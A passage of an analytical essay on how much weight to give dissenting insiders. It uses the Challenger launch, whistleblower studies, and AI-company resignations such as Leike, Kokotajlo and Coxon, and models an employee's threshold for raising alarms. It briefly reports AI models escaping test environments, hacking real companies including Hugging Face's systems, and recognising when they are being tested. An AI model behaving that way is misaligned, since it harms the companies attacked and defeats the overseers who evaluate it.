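In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a full analysis of the 23 flights. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, the launch temperature they used, and about 2% at 60°F. The first figure is uncertain because it extends the trend 22 degrees below the coldest of those flights. Still, it suggests that the case for waiting was strong and that existing data could have supported it.

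Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of data, blamed the engineers. He argued that they had the right theory and the necessary information, and that a single graph of damage against temperature would have stopped the launch. Robison and colleagues answer that the engineers didn't have the temperatures for all the earlier flights, although they had tried to get them. Tufte's graph also mixes air temperatures with ring temperatures and combines different kinds of damage, while the engineers were worried specifically about gas blowing past the rings.

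Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but his reply is convincing on the main point. The engineers had asked for the temperatures and not received them, so they could not readily have drawn the graph. The charts were still flawed, because the engineers could at least have told NASA how many flights had no damage and that they were missing the temperatures. Tufte's graph might not have changed anyone's mind, since NASA had already heard a clear recommendation not to launch and had asked Thiokol to reconsider.

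### Who had to prove what?

Thiokol's managers later explained their change of mind partly by saying that the engineers could not prove it was unsafe to fly below 53°F. That reversed the usual burden of proof, under which engineers had to show before each flight that the shuttle was ready. Participants disagreed about whether the burden had been reversed. Robison and colleagues quote a NASA official, George Hardy, who said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. But because the forecast was below the 40°F limit in the boosters' certification, they find it hard to see how NASA could have thought the shuttle ready unless it assumed that the flight would succeed until someone proved otherwise.

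The same evidence can lead to opposite decisions, depending on who has the burden of proof. With a 13% chance of disaster, an engineer couldn't prove that the launch would fail, and a manager couldn't show that it was safe. The launch would therefore go ahead if the engineer had to prove the danger, and be stopped if the manager had to prove safety.

A better approach is to compare how bad the two possible mistakes would be. By the statisticians' estimates, waiting for 60°F would have reduced the chance of disaster by 11 percentage points, so waiting was worthwhile if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as the delay (1/0.11). Nobody had those estimates that night, but even a reduction of one percentage point would have justified waiting if the loss was more than 100 times as bad as the delay.

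*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies the same thinking to AI and argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less evidence people should need before they take it seriously. One objection is that the *Challenger* engineers had objective probabilities and people worried about AI don't. But the engineers had no large trials either, only a couple of dozen flights and some bench tests. The other objection is that a low bar would let anyone block anything by describing a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that people's estimates of the danger from AI are far from tiny, which answers the objection only if those estimates have some support.

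Boisjoly and his colleagues asked NASA to launch only within the range of temperatures at which shuttles had already flown. This was a more modest demand than proof of safety, which no shuttle could have met. An organisation can meet such a demand, and an outsider can check whether it has.

Past flights can give only limited reassurance, however. The Presidential Commission found that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem with the joints, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Each safe return made the damage look more tolerable. Those flights were evidence that a damaged ring didn't always cause a disaster, but none had taken place anywhere near 29°F.

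### Thirty whistleblowers

*Challenger* alone is weak evidence that dissenters are usually right and that organisations should therefore listen to them. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides some systematic evidence about people who report wrongdoing. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries between 1978 and 2020.

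At least 90% of these people were insiders, and half first reported the problem within their own organisation. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, a range that reflects missing information in some cases. At least 87% seem to have had moral motives, and at least a third also had a grudge. So an employer who discovers that a critic has a grudge hasn't learned much about whether the criticism is true.

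The cases can't show how often dissenters are right. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only people whose reports succeeded and that it favours famous cases. Two industries could each have 1,000 internal warnings, with 900 correct in one and only 30 correct in the other. If journalists wrote about only 30 correct warnings from each, the two lists of famous whistleblowers would look the same.

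Official statistics have the opposite problem. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people, or about one for every 530 tips. The other tips weren't necessarily false, since some may have been true but too minor to pursue, and others may still have been under investigation.

Most of the 30 whistleblowers also had an easier question to answer than Ruth, who is estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened. In 80% of the cases the wrongdoing was still going on, and nearly all of the whistleblowers knew its general nature and extent. Someone who has seen falsified accounts, for example, can know that a fraud has taken place.

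False alarms about future dangers are especially easy to forget. In 1946, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman worried that an underwater atomic test might set off a fusion reaction in the sea, though he admitted he was no expert in nuclear physics. The test went ahead, and few people now remember his warning, although many remember Boisjoly's.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. It makes Boisjoly's warning look like knowledge and Bridgman's look silly. But if the statisticians' 13% estimate was about right, *Challenger* was likely to survive the launch. If it had, Boisjoly might have been remembered at the company as the man who wanted to delay a shuttle over nothing, even though his evidence would have been just as good.

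A company could learn more by recording every serious warning, with the reasons and a probability, before anyone knows the outcome. Even then, it shouldn't count a warning as a mistake just because no disaster followed. If an engineer warned only of dangers that really had a 13% chance of causing disaster, disaster would follow about one warning in eight, and colleagues who looked only at outcomes would call the other seven false alarms. If the chance were 2%, they would call about 49 in 50 false alarms, even though the warnings were just as accurate.

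## What have dissenters in AI companies known and claimed?

AI companies have had dissenters for years, but events have confirmed or refuted few of their warnings. A single warning can contain several claims that need different evidence, yet people tend to accept or reject it whole, depending on whether they trust the person who gave it. If Ruth went public, she might say that a tool crashed in six tasks, which she observed, and that a clean run would have reached the threshold, which is an interpretation of a test result. If she added that somebody will use the model to make a weapon, she would be making a forecast, and if she said the company is reckless to release it, she would be judging the company's conduct.

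| Kind of claim | Evidence it needs | How far inside access helps |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Records or other witnesses | A great deal, since outsiders may have no other source |
| Reading of a test result | The results, the method and knowledge of the subject | A lot with the results, less with what they mean |
| Forecast | An account of how it would happen, and a record of past forecasts | A little, mainly through early sight of new models |
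| Judgement of conduct | The facts, and a standard for how a company should act | With the facts, but not with the standard |

### Blake Lemoine and the chatbot

In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told the *Washington Post* that the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings. He had spent months talking to it, and he published a long conversation in which LaMDA called itself a person and wrote that it was afraid of being turned off. Google's reviewers told him the evidence did not support his conclusion, and most outside experts agreed. Google put him on leave and dismissed him in July.

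Lemoine risked his job for his belief that LaMDA was sentient, so he was very probably sincere. LaMDA also did produce the sentences he reported. But they were weak evidence of sentience, because LaMDA had learned to continue human writing, which is full of people and fictional robots describing their feelings. It would probably have produced similar sentences whether or not it felt anything. Suppose the chance of such a conversation was 95% if LaMDA was sentient and 90% if it wasn't. Someone who had previously put the chance that LaMDA was sentient at 1% should then have raised it to barely more than 1%.

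Lemoine had also asked leading questions, telling LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people to know it was sentient. When a reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine said it had told her what she wanted to hear. He may well be right, but that would explain his own conversation equally well. His access let him have more conversations with LaMDA than an outsider could, but a chatbot with no feelings might well have produced any of them.

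### OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The first remark was an observation that other people could confirm. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the team's work 20% of its computing power, and within days of Leike's departure *Fortune* reported, citing several unnamed sources, that the team never got it. The remark about shiny products was a judgement, because somebody could accept every fact about the computing power and still think that OpenAI had balanced safety and products sensibly.

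Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI a month earlier because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly as its systems became more powerful. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, he risked about $2 million in shares, or 85% of his family's net worth. An online post cited by AIWI says over 500 former employees were already bound by such agreements. Once the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo's claim about the agreements was especially strong for an insider's claim because anyone could check it by reading the document.

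In June, Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India without the approval of the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied using the model but later admitted that it had. Kokotajlo also put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. Microsoft's admission made him more credible about what had happened at OpenAI, but it did not support his 70% estimate, which depended on systems that nobody had yet built.

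That same month, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". They argued that AI companies know a good deal about the risks of their systems that the public doesn't, and have only weak obligations to share it. They asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously.

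The letter was a complaint about how companies treat information, and OpenAI's exit agreements had already shown that the complaint was justified. It made no claim about any particular model, though readers could easily have taken it as a sign that the thirteen signatories knew of some hidden danger. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about.

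Some later reports also fit Leike's account. AIWI lists one from April 2025, in which unnamed insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. They also said that testers had once found dangerous capabilities only two months into a six-month testing period, so a week-long test could miss such capabilities. AIWI did not ask the companies for their side. Even if every detail is correct, the report shows only that OpenAI was testing less thoroughly, and does not establish whether any released model could have caused mass harm.

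### What Jacob Coxon claimed

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), his main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would automatically improve its own abilities.

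The posts, most of which appear in Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, contain claims of all four kinds:

- He observed that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in public express fear in private.
- He read a recent incident, in which AI models under test attacked the systems of the company Hugging Face, as a "warning shot".
- He forecast that there would soon be superhuman systems able to "hack anything" and to acquire real power.
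- He judged that entering this race was "a hubristic gamble" that no private company should launch by itself.

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would do so later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He called the safety work at both companies inadequate to that pressure but, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call it fake.

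A statement in a company's favour is more credible from a critic than from the company's spokesman. But Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months by his own account, and critics say six weeks. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) calls him a safety researcher, but he trained models rather than testing them or building safeguards. He could have missed a lot, both good and bad.

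His charge that Anthropic is not acting responsibly therefore depends mostly on his forecast. If self-improving AI is as close and as dangerous as he thinks, a company that races towards it is irresponsible even if it follows all its own procedures. Someone who expects slow progress could consider the same conduct careful. Several more years at Anthropic might not have shown him which forecast is right.

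Much of the criticism concerned the post's publicity and its effect on the public, neither of which bears on whether Coxon is right. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Coxon had evidently planned the announcement, as most people with a message do. Fortune (2026) complained that posts like his leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. The post drew 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's resignation, but that has no bearing on whether he is right either.

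A more serious objection is that talk of danger helps sell AI. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that sceptics see companies' warnings as an attempt to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon answered that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested and had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still has shares in OpenAI, but he wrote that many people there had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which he would be unlikely to say if he were trying to raise the share price.

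### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. His own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade was more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Aligning superintelligence means getting systems far more capable than people to do what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Nolan reports that Marks said companies keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

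These replies are strong evidence for what Coxon said about his colleagues' beliefs, because Hubinger and Marks were reporting their own. Hubinger is also well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan. But three people at one company who have discussed the same incidents provide much less evidence about whether AI will kill everyone than three independent forecasters would.

People also blurred the figures when they repeated them. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", without giving a probability, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to 2036. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger had offered the number only as his own, but in an interview broadcast by TPT, a public television station, a reporter who had spoken to Coxon paraphrased the Anthropic staff as saying "We think there's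 a more than 10 percent chance".

Marks also claimed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." This may be evidence of danger if people become more worried as they see more. But Anthropic's founders were worried before they started the company. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016. If the most senior people were already worried when they arrived, outsiders can infer little from this pattern about what the company has found since.

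Coxon's change of mind may be more informative. He joined Anthropic partly for its reputation on safety, but after some months there he concluded that no company could currently be trusted to build AI that outperforms people at most tasks. However, the hacking incidents of that summer may have changed his view, and outsiders could read about those too.

### Agreeing on the danger and still building

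According to paddo, Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disputed. Amodei had called on the industry to slow down a day earlier. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as believing that even an extra year or two spent on making AI safe could greatly reduce the risk. But he also wrote that a slower pace "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

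In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a company that refuses to build AI either deprives people of its benefits, which could include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, or simply leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. He also argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train and test their models, so a careful developer can lower it.

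Two people can share all of Amodei's and Coxon's fears and still disagree about this. Suppose they both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if the companies race with Anthropic among them, at 12% if Anthropic stops and the others race on without its safety work, and at 4% if all the companies agree to slow down. They also agree that there is a 20% chance of such an agreement if Anthropic keeps building. The total risk is then

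0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.8%.

One of them thinks that if Anthropic stopped, the shock would raise the chance of an agreement to 50%. That gives a risk of 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 12% = 8%, so Anthropic should stop. The other thinks the chance would rise only to 30%, which gives 9.6%, so Anthropic should continue. At 40%, stopping and continuing would carry the same risk. They disagree only about how rival companies and governments would react, and an AI researcher has no special knowledge of that.

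They might also value the benefits differently. Someone who expects AI to save millions of lives a year will accept more risk to get it sooner than someone who thinks the cures can wait.

The gap between Coxon and Amodei was narrower than some commentators suggested. Paddo thinks that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", but Coxon told ABC News that the call for a slowdown was "a substantial step" towards what he wanted. Other critics were much harder to satisfy. In November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström wants the car to stop. He first took Amodei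 to be proposing 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 after the November promise.

How much people want Anthropic to change also depends on how hard they think the technical problem is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company looks great to people who think the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods, while those who think the problems are well beyond those methods see a grim outlook whichever company leads.

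The computer scientist Newport doesn't expect AI to cause extinction, but he still wants companies to stop some of their work on it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. Such an agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out. Newport thinks the danger comes from agents that have hacking tools, few restrictions and days to run without supervision, and he wants companies to stop developing them immediately. Hubinger puts the risk of extinction above 10%, yet works at a company that builds frontier AI, some of the same work that Newport wants to end.

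### Insiders who think the danger is overstated

When Leike resigned, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that nobody yet had even the hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat, so it made little sense to talk of urgently controlling systems smarter than people. LeCun has long argued that language models understand little of the physical world and plan poorly. He expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines, by improving each design before anyone builds a much more powerful one.

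The comparison with a cat looks much weaker now. By September 2026, models had broken out of test environments and hacked real companies, and OpenAI was briefing reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its systems. LeCun's point about the physical world may still hold, since a model can hack companies and do mathematics without being able to run a laboratory. His argument about gradual improvement matters most to Amodei's proposal. LeCun expected safety work to keep up, and Amodei wants to slow down because he thinks it is failing to.

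Andrew Ng, who helped found the Google Brain research group, argued in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they wanted regulation that would hold back free, open competitors. That motive could explain why a company exaggerates the risk, but it doesn't explain well why an employee would give up his shares and ask for limits on his own employer.

The sceptics have interests too. When LeCun made his remark, Meta was giving its models away and stood to lose from strict rules. He has since started a company whose success depends on a different kind of AI. Neither his forecast nor Coxon's rests mainly on inside information, so an outsider can assess most of both arguments.

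Sceptical insiders are also easy to overlook. An engineer who thinks her company's models are harmless has no reason to resign in protest, and if she leaves for a better job, newspapers won't report that she wasn't worried. A list of people who made public statements about risk when they left AI companies will therefore consist almost entirely of worried people, however many unworried people also left.

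### What does a resignation add?

A resignation that costs a lot of money is good evidence of sincerity, because few people would give up that much for a claim they didn't believe. It is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers would be seriously worried if its work were extremely dangerous, and 200 would be worried even if it weren't. If each worried researcher has a 1% chance of resigning publicly this year, the chance of at least one public resignation is 95% if the work is dangerous and 87% if it isn't. An outsider who put the chance of extreme danger at 10% should raise it to about 11% on hearing that somebody has resigned.

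What a dissenter says can justify a larger change in belief if it includes private facts. Kokotajlo revealed a contract and an unapproved test. Coxon revealed less, and published no document or test result. He told ABC News that conversations about the big risks came up about twice a week wherever one worked at Anthropic, which is useful evidence about the mood there. He also told Mills that models knowing they are being tested was now "just a daily fact" of the work, a claim about the models that other testers can check.

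Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, gave outsiders even less to check. He wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", and Gizmodo observed that he didn't name them. A warning that doesn't mention a particular danger gives readers no reason to raise their estimate of one, though its author may know something specific that confidentiality prevents them from sharing.

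Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Coxon was saying something others had said before. Outsiders learn hardly more from the tenth resignation than from the second unless it brings new evidence, just as they learn little from additional experts who rely on the same source.

### Signatures and silence

Staff can also speak out without leaving. In a letter of July 2026, employees of several frontier companies called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan reports more than 1,300 signatories. That is far too many to dismiss as a few malcontents, but the letter doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both want such tools.

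A sudden increase in public concern may not reflect new evidence. Paddo describes the replies to Coxon as a preference cascade, in which people admit to a belief they already held once they see others do so. Each person who speaks makes it safer for the next, so the number who express worry publicly can rise quickly even if the number who are worried stays the same.

A former employee's silence is weak evidence that she isn't worried if contracts and money keep most worried people quiet. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that she is seriously worried. If half of all worried people speak out, her silence should lower that to about 18%. If only 2% speak out, it should lower it only to 29.6%. Anyone reassured by the silence of OpenAI's former staff before May 2024 was wrong to be, because their agreements kept them from criticising the company and from mentioning the agreements.

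OpenAI has dropped those terms, but other pressures remain. Staff still can't share confidential test results. Many own shares, and Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Speaking anonymously is risky too. AIWI describes a February 2026 report that OpenAI had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and documents, and used it to identify employees who could have seen leaked information.

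Worried employees may also keep quiet for reasons other than fear. They may think, as Hubinger seems to, that they can do more good by staying, or that Coxon has already said what they would say. Employees who aren't worried keep quiet because they have nothing to announce. An anonymous survey, run by an independent body and letting every employee enter a probability of catastrophe, would give outsiders a better idea of how many employees are in each group.

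## How sure must an employee be before raising the alarm?

Some worried employees keep quiet because they aren't sure they are right. Ruth isn't sure either. She puts the chance that the model has the dangerous capability at 40% and the chance of a catastrophe at 2%. Whether that is enough to act on depends on the action she is considering, since asking Daniel a question and calling a newspaper have very different consequences if she is wrong. Some philosophers think the stakes also affect what she can reasonably believe.

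### Stakes and belief

In *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, Fantl and McGrath (2002) describe a traveller in Boston who hears from a stranger that the next train stops in Foxboro. She can take his word for it if she is on holiday and hardly cares where the train stops, but she should check if her career depends on getting to Foxboro. She has the same evidence in both cases, but Fantl and McGrath think she is justified in believing the stranger only when little is at stake.

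Their view, called pragmatic encroachment, is that whether a belief is justified depends partly on what is at stake for the believer. Evidentialists hold that two people with the same evidence are equally justified, whatever they stand to lose. They can explain the train case with the philosopher Richard Foley's distinction between rational belief, which depends only on evidence, and responsible belief, which has a higher standard the more important the question is. On this account, the traveller whose career is at stake is as rational as the holidaymaker if she believes the stranger, but it would be irresponsible of her not to check.

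Fantl and McGrath's main argument is that you can act on what you know. If you know that the train stops in Foxboro, and that boarding it is best if it does, you should board. So if you shouldn't board without checking, you don't know. Ruth is 98% sure that the release will cause no disaster. If she knew this, she would also know that an investigation would be a waste of time. But a one in fifty chance of a million deaths is clearly worth investigating, so on this view she doesn't know that the release is safe, and she isn't justified in simply believing that it is. High stakes make it harder to justify believing that the release is safe, but no easier to justify believing that it is dangerous, because they add no evidence of danger.

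On this view, a recruit in marketing who has glanced at the score might know that the model is safe, while the manager who has read every log and must approve the release does not. Fantl and McGrath, in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, call this kind of consequence "hard to swallow". Weatherson replied in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment* (2005) that their argument doesn't establish a practical condition on justification.

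Ruth doesn't have to settle this, because the dispute is mostly about yes-or-no belief. The philosopher Jason Stanley thinks stakes can change even probabilities, but Fantl and McGrath disagree. Rolling a six doesn't become less likely because someone offers you a large bet on it. Likewise, Ruth's 2% estimate shouldn't rise to 20% because a million people might die, or fall to 0.1% because the launch is valuable.

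### Deciding that the evidence is strong enough

A company still has to turn probabilities into decisions, because a model either gets stronger safeguards or doesn't. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists face the same problem whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide how much is enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. They should be much more certain that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before they set off the first atomic bomb, and whether they had thought about the problem in those terms.

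Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Douglas illustrates it in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* with experiments on whether dioxins cause cancer in animals. A looser standard of statistical significance produces more false alarms but fewer missed dangers, and only a better experiment reduces both. Scientists also take inductive risks earlier, when they choose a method or classify an unclear result, and the people who use their findings may never hear about those choices.

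Somebody at Ruth's company made such a choice by scoring a crashed task as a failure. The model's score is then 22 out of 40, or 55%, below the 60% threshold. Without the six crashed tasks, it would have been 22 out of 34, or 65%, above the threshold. Counting crashes as failures makes a false alarm less likely but false reassurance more likely. A manager who sees only the final score can't weigh those two risks.

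According to Douglas, values help determine how much evidence to demand, but they are not evidence themselves. Ruth can ask for a more thorough test because a disaster would be terrible, but she can't treat how terrible it would be as evidence that it will happen.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already answered that stating a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. This reply is weak, since Ruth can be 40% confident without accepting a theory about her own confidence. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk*, thinks that Rudner's defenders have not refuted Jeffrey's objection. But Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that people who advise policy-makers can't avoid value judgements in practice,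 partly because of the format in which they have to report their results. Ruth can follow Jeffrey's advice if she can write "about 0.4, and here is why", but not if the company's form only lets her tick "pass" or "fail".

### A threshold for acting

Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to raise an alarm, and *p* is her credence that the danger is real. If it is, the alarm brings a benefit *B*. If it isn't, the alarm has a cost *C*, such as wasted time or a needless delay. Staying silent counts as zero. On average, the alarm does more good than harm if

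*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a true alarm does 99 times as much good as a false one does harm, the threshold for raising it is a 1% chance that it is true. If the good and harm are equal, the threshold is 50%.

Each step Ruth could take has its own threshold. In the table, *p* is her credence that the model has the dangerous capability. The costs and benefits are in the same invented units, and each benefit allows for the chance that the step achieves nothing.

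| Step | Cost if the alarm is false | Benefit if it is true | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a colleague | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| Report internally | 50 | 4,950 | 1% |
| Tell a regulator | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Go public | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% |

Asking a colleague takes half an hour, and if Ruth is wrong, the colleague can tell her. An internal report takes up investigators' time but stays inside the company. A regulator can compel the company to act, but may need weeks to understand a test that Daniel could explain in an hour. Going public can damage the company and public trust in later warnings, and Ruth can't take it back. It also does less good than people might expect, because it may tell would-be attackers which model to try.

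With a credence of 0.4, Ruth should report internally and could justify telling a regulator, but she shouldn't go public. Daniel's 0.8 is high enough for him to go public, but if he gives Hanna's view equal weight, his credence falls to 0.45, which is too low. Even Hanna, at 0.1, is far above the threshold for an internal report, so disagreement matters most for the drastic steps.

A low threshold for acting doesn't permit Ruth to exaggerate the danger. The threshold isn't a legal standard, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that SB 53 will protect her.

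Reporting may also cost Ruth something whether she is right or wrong. If that personal cost is *K*, the threshold rises to

(*C* + *K*) / (*B* + *C*).

With *B* at 99 and *C* at 1, a personal loss of 10 raises the threshold from 1% to 11%. An employee who fears dismissal may therefore keep quiet about a danger she would otherwise report. If a company punishes people for raising concerns, only employees who are very confident or very brave will raise them.

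### When the stakes are vast

The benefits in the table are modest for a possible catastrophe. If the model has the dangerous capability, Ruth's other estimates imply a 5% chance of a million deaths, or 50,000 deaths on average. Suppose a needless public alarm would do as much harm as ten deaths. If going public would prevent all 50,000 of those expected deaths, the threshold is 10/50,010, or about one in 5,000. If eight billion lives were at stake, it would be about one in 800 million. Critics can fairly object that this would justify alarm on almost no evidence, since few people can be that sure a given disaster won't happen.

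The benefit, *B*, should include only the deaths that the alarm would prevent. If going public has a 1% chance of stopping a disaster that an internal report wouldn't stop, *B* falls from 50,000 lives to 500, and the threshold rises to about 2%.

The harm from a false alarm also grows with the stakes, because a false alarm makes people less likely to heed a true one. Suppose a false alarm lowers the chance that people will heed the next warning by two percentage points, and there is a 50% chance that the next warning will be true and concern an equally large disaster. The expected harm from the false alarm is then at least 0.02 × 0.5 × *B*, or 1% of *B*, so the threshold for raising the alarm can't fall below about 1%, however many lives are at stake.

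These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it, because someone who changes the invented figures can still get a tiny threshold. But a tiny threshold is of little use to a person who can't tell a one in a million chance from a one in a billion chance. A danger that nobody can explain, like the dropped pencil that might destroy the world, gives no reason for alarm. Ruth's case is much stronger, because she can describe how the harm could happen, and 2% is not a tiny probability.

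A one in a thousand chance of mass death is a good enough reason to take a small step, such as asking a colleague a question.

### The unilateralist's curse

Ruth is not the only person who could go public. Suppose the model is harmless, and ten employees each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that they must tell the newspapers. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

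or 40%. With fifty employees, it is 92%.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value. It can arise even if everyone is unbiased and wants only the common good. One of their examples is the secret of how a hydrogen bomb works. By the late 1970s, probably four governments knew it, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Then the staff of *The Progressive* magazine worked it out and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was harmful.

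The 40% figure assumes that the ten employees make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same misleading log, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance of at least one false alarm will be closer to 5%.

When several people could each act alone, Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each become less willing to do so, until the group no longer acts too often. They can do this by sharing their evidence and reasoning. If that isn't possible, each person can ask how likely the danger would be if they were the most worried of everyone who could act. In one simple model, if only one person could act, they should go ahead if the benefit seems at all positive. If four people could act, each should go ahead only if the benefit seems at least as large as the typical error in their estimates.

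People can also keep their own view and let the group decide, for example by a vote. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought". Ruth could keep her credence of 0.4 but decide against going public because most of her informed colleagues think it would do harm.

The obvious counterexample is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most others with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a fair vote might include outsiders affected by the secret, and that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures. They also concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, because other pressures held people back too much. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against them.

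Employees of AI companies face such pressures too, including confidentiality agreements, unvested shares and fear of dismissal. If these already keep too many people quiet, advice to conform will make the problem worse. The advice best suits acts that one person can carry out and nobody can undo, such as publishing the details of a dangerous capability. It gives Ruth hardly any reason to withhold an internal report, because reporting leaves the decision to others and gives them more evidence.

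The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block an action. If a true warning must pass through five managers, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly stopping it, the chance that it never reaches the top is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The night before *Challenger* launched, one project manager kept the engineers' objections from the officials who made the final decision.

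### When everyone waits for someone else

A real danger may also go unreported because each witness leaves it to the others. Game theorists study this problem as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose ten employees notice a danger. Whoever reports it would suffer 1 unit of harm, but all ten would suffer 10 units each if nobody did. A sole witness would certainly report it, but with ten witnesses, each would prefer that somebody else did.

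If all ten reason in the same way, each is torn between reporting and waiting when the chance that none of the other nine will report is exactly 1/10. Each of them then stays silent with probability

(1/10)^(1/9) ≈ 0.774,

and the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.774¹⁰, or about 8%. If fear of retaliation raises the cost of reporting from 1 to 5, the chance rises to 46%. Adding witnesses makes silence more likely in this model, although every one of them would have spoken up alone.

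Real people also take one another's calm as a sign that little is wrong. Ruth may think the crashes can't matter much because Daniel hasn't complained to the manager, while Daniel hasn't complained because he assumes Ruth has already put them in her report. Ruth should ask whether the manager knows about the crashes, which would correct both mistakes. If nobody is sure, she and Daniel should agree on who will write to the manager that day.

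### When is it right to go public?

The philosopher Richard De George proposed a well-known rule of thumb for engineers who think a product is unsafe, which *DeGeorge's Conditions* reproduces. An engineer is morally permitted to go public if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
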